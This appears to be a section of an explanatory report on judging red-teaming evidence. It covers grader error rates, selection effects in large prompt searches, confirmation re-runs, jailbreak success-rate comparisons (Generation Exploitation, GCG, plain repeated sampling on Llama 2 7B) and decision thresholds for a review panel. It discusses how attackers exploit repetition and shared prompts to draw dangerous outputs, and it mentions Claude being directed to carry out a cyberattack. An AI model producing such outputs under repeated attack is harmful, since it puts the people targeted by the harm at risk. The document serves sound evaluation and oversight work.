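The estimates divide the number of dangerous re-runs found by 180 instead of 200, because the grader misses a tenth of dangerous outputs. Prompt A might ask for a summary of a crime novel in which someone poisons a guest. The grader keeps flagging the summaries because they mention poison, so this false find passes with more flags than any real one. A team that reported only flags would probably have put it at the top of its report.

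The panel can now state that the model produced dangerous output on eight occasions, and that three prompts do so at a rate the team could measure. D's rate is the most likely to be an overestimate, because D barely passed. The other five finds are also confirmed, but their rates are unknown. If one of them was never flagged in 200 re-runs, its rate is probably below about 1.7%.

Under an absolute ban, the panel has proof of eight breaches. Under a limit of 1% for any prompt, it has to allow for the 18 candidates, so a result shows a breach only if it would have less than a 0.28% chance of occurring at a true rate of 1%. B's result easily meets this test, and C's just meets it, at 0.24%. D's result, at 3.6%, doesn't, though it would have been enough if the team had tested only D. Under a limit on ordinary conversations, the panel can't reach a verdict.

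The eight original outputs can still be used to estimate the rate of dangerous outputs across the whole search. Each grader catches 90% of dangerous outputs, so eight survivors suggest that the search produced about ten (8/0.81), or one in 20,000. The plausible range is about 4 to 19 dangerous outputs. Selection doesn't inflate this rate because the team counts every output it generated. The estimate applies only to this mix of prompts, and it would fail if the search had altered its prompts to get higher scores.

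### Whether the search discredits the find

Attackers search too, so the worst case matters even if it is rare. This answers a developer who might object that anyone who tries 200,000 times will find something.

The numbers partly support this answer. An attacker who already has prompt B needs about 18 tries on average to get a dangerous output, and 52 tries for a 95% chance. An attacker who doesn't have the prompt and uses the team's method has to generate about 20,000 outputs for each dangerous one, then pick it out from about 100 false flags. With only 1,000 tries, about one such attacker in 20 would get a dangerous output. But attackers can share prompts, so only one of them has to do the search. A single output may also be enough for some kinds of harm. If an attacker gets working instructions for a weapon, for example, it hardly matters whether the prompt would work again.

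However, the worst-case argument doesn't justify an inflated number. An attacker who reuses a prompt gets its usual results, not the lucky one that made the team notice it. In the earlier example, the attacker would get an average danger score of 29, not 63.

The developer has a stronger case about ordinary use. The team wrote its prompts to draw out dangerous answers, and few users send anything like them. If one ordinary request in 10,000 resembled the search's prompts, and no other request were risky, about one request in 200 million would get a dangerous answer. Nearly every user could ignore that risk, though a service that answers a billion requests a day would still give about five dangerous answers daily. Nobody can calculate the real figure without knowing what users ask. Anthropic likewise considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude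 to carry out a cyberattack.

A worst-case claim is easier to judge if it includes the attacker's resources, for example "someone with 1,000 tries and no access to the model's internals". A panel can test that claim by giving new testers the same resources and counting how many succeed.

### Comparing success rates

Some rules compare models, such as a rule that a new version must be no easier to attack than the old one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* distinguishes attacks that provide an "existence proof", an example of bad behaviour with no attempt to measure it, from attacks that produce a success rate. It sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison of success rates.

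The rates must first estimate quantities that are worth comparing. The paper examines an earlier study in which a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and a rival, GCG, on 31%. Generation Exploitation had 392 tries per request, and a request counted as a success if the output that a scoring model ranked highest was harmful. GCG had one final output per request. A request with a 1% chance of working on a single try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the gap doesn't show which method is better.

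To test how much repetition alone can achieve, the researchers sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a very high temperature. Their grader found at least one success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had given 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries each. On the same model, it reported a success rate of 88% for the best method and under 60% for most. The two studies used different graders, and some of the 83% may be grading mistakes, since each try is another chance for one. Still, a panel shouldn't credit an attack with a high success rate until someone has compared it with plain repetition.

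The second condition is that the test measures those quantities accurately. In the paper's example, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of each model's answers, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second model. Because overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, the paper recommends reporting a grader's performance separately for each model, and for each attack method where that matters.

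### What a report must disclose

A panel can check most of the reasoning described here if the report includes the following:

- The complete record of each find, with the exact prompt, model version, settings and any tool results.
- The number of prompts and outputs in the search, including abandoned branches and earlier searches that found nothing.
- The selection rule, such as a cut-off or a top fifty, and whether the search stopped at the first flag or changed its prompts in response to scores.
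- The definition of danger, the grader's instructions, and its error rates on labelled outputs like those in the search.
- The human readers' verdicts, including their disagreements and what they knew when they read.
- Every re-run of every candidate, including failures and crashed runs, along with the plan the team wrote beforehand.

Some of this could help attackers, so a team may want to show the prompts to the panel in confidence and publish only a hash of the prompts.

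If a team withholds the number of outputs it searched, the panel can work out how large a search would have to be to produce a find like this by mistake. The table uses the running example's error rates, with two readers who each wrongly flag 5% of harmless outputs, and assumes that all mistakes are independent.

| Checks the output has passed | Harmless outputs per false survivor |
|---|---|
| First grader | 200 |
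| Both graders | 20,000 |
| Both graders and both readers | 8 million |

If only one grader has flagged the output, a search of a few hundred outputs could explain the flag, so the panel should give it almost no weight. If the output has passed all the checks, not knowing how many outputs were searched matters much less, though it still matters if the organisation can run very large searches. With these error rates, a search as large as Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts would let through about 60 harmless ones.

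The same reasoning applies to a confirmation run. Six flags in 200 samples are enough to pass if the team tested 18 candidates, but not if it tested 100 and reported only the successes. The panel can avoid this problem by drawing its own samples from the prompt, because luck in the team's search can't affect them. But unless the panel also knows how many prompts the team searched, it can't tell how hard this one was to find, and it should make no finding about ordinary use or an attacker's effort.

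A developer who reports finding nothing should also say how many outputs were searched. Finding nothing in 1,000 outputs is consistent with a danger rate of 0.3%, even with a perfect grader. If the number is missing, the panel should assume the search was small when nothing was found and large when somebody reports a find, since these assumptions are less favourable to whoever withheld the number.

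### False accusations and missed breaches

How sure a panel should be depends on the harm each mistake would do. If F is the harm of a false accusation and M the harm of a missed breach, the panel does less harm on average by accusing when

probability of a real breach > F / (F + M)

Suppose a false accusation does ten times as much harm as a missed breach. The panel then needs the probability of a breach to be at least 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. In the running example, the odds of a real breach are about 1 to 111 after a flag from the first grader and about 4 to 5 after flags from both graders. If two readers independently agree that it is a breach, the odds rise to about 290 to 1, well above the threshold. But if the second grader shares many of the first one's mistakes, as in the earlier example where 30% of the false flags also misled it, the odds after both readers agree are only about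 9 to 1. The panel should then have another expert read the output before it accuses anyone.

Milder steps need less certainty. If asking a developer for its logs does a thousandth of the harm of a missed breach, a 0.1% probability of a breach justifies the request. Even the first grader's flag is enough, since it puts the probability at 0.9%. A temporary pause in a model's release falls between a request for logs and a public accusation, because the developer can resume the release if the claim fails. A public accusation and the release of a model whose files anyone can download are both hard to reverse, so the panel has to weigh those cases with less information than it would like.

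A panel that doesn't find a breach also shouldn't declare the model safe, because the confirmation run in the example would miss most candidates with a 2% flag rate. An accurate verdict is "not shown, in a test that would usually have detected a rate of 5%", which leaves the question open in case someone later provides more samples.
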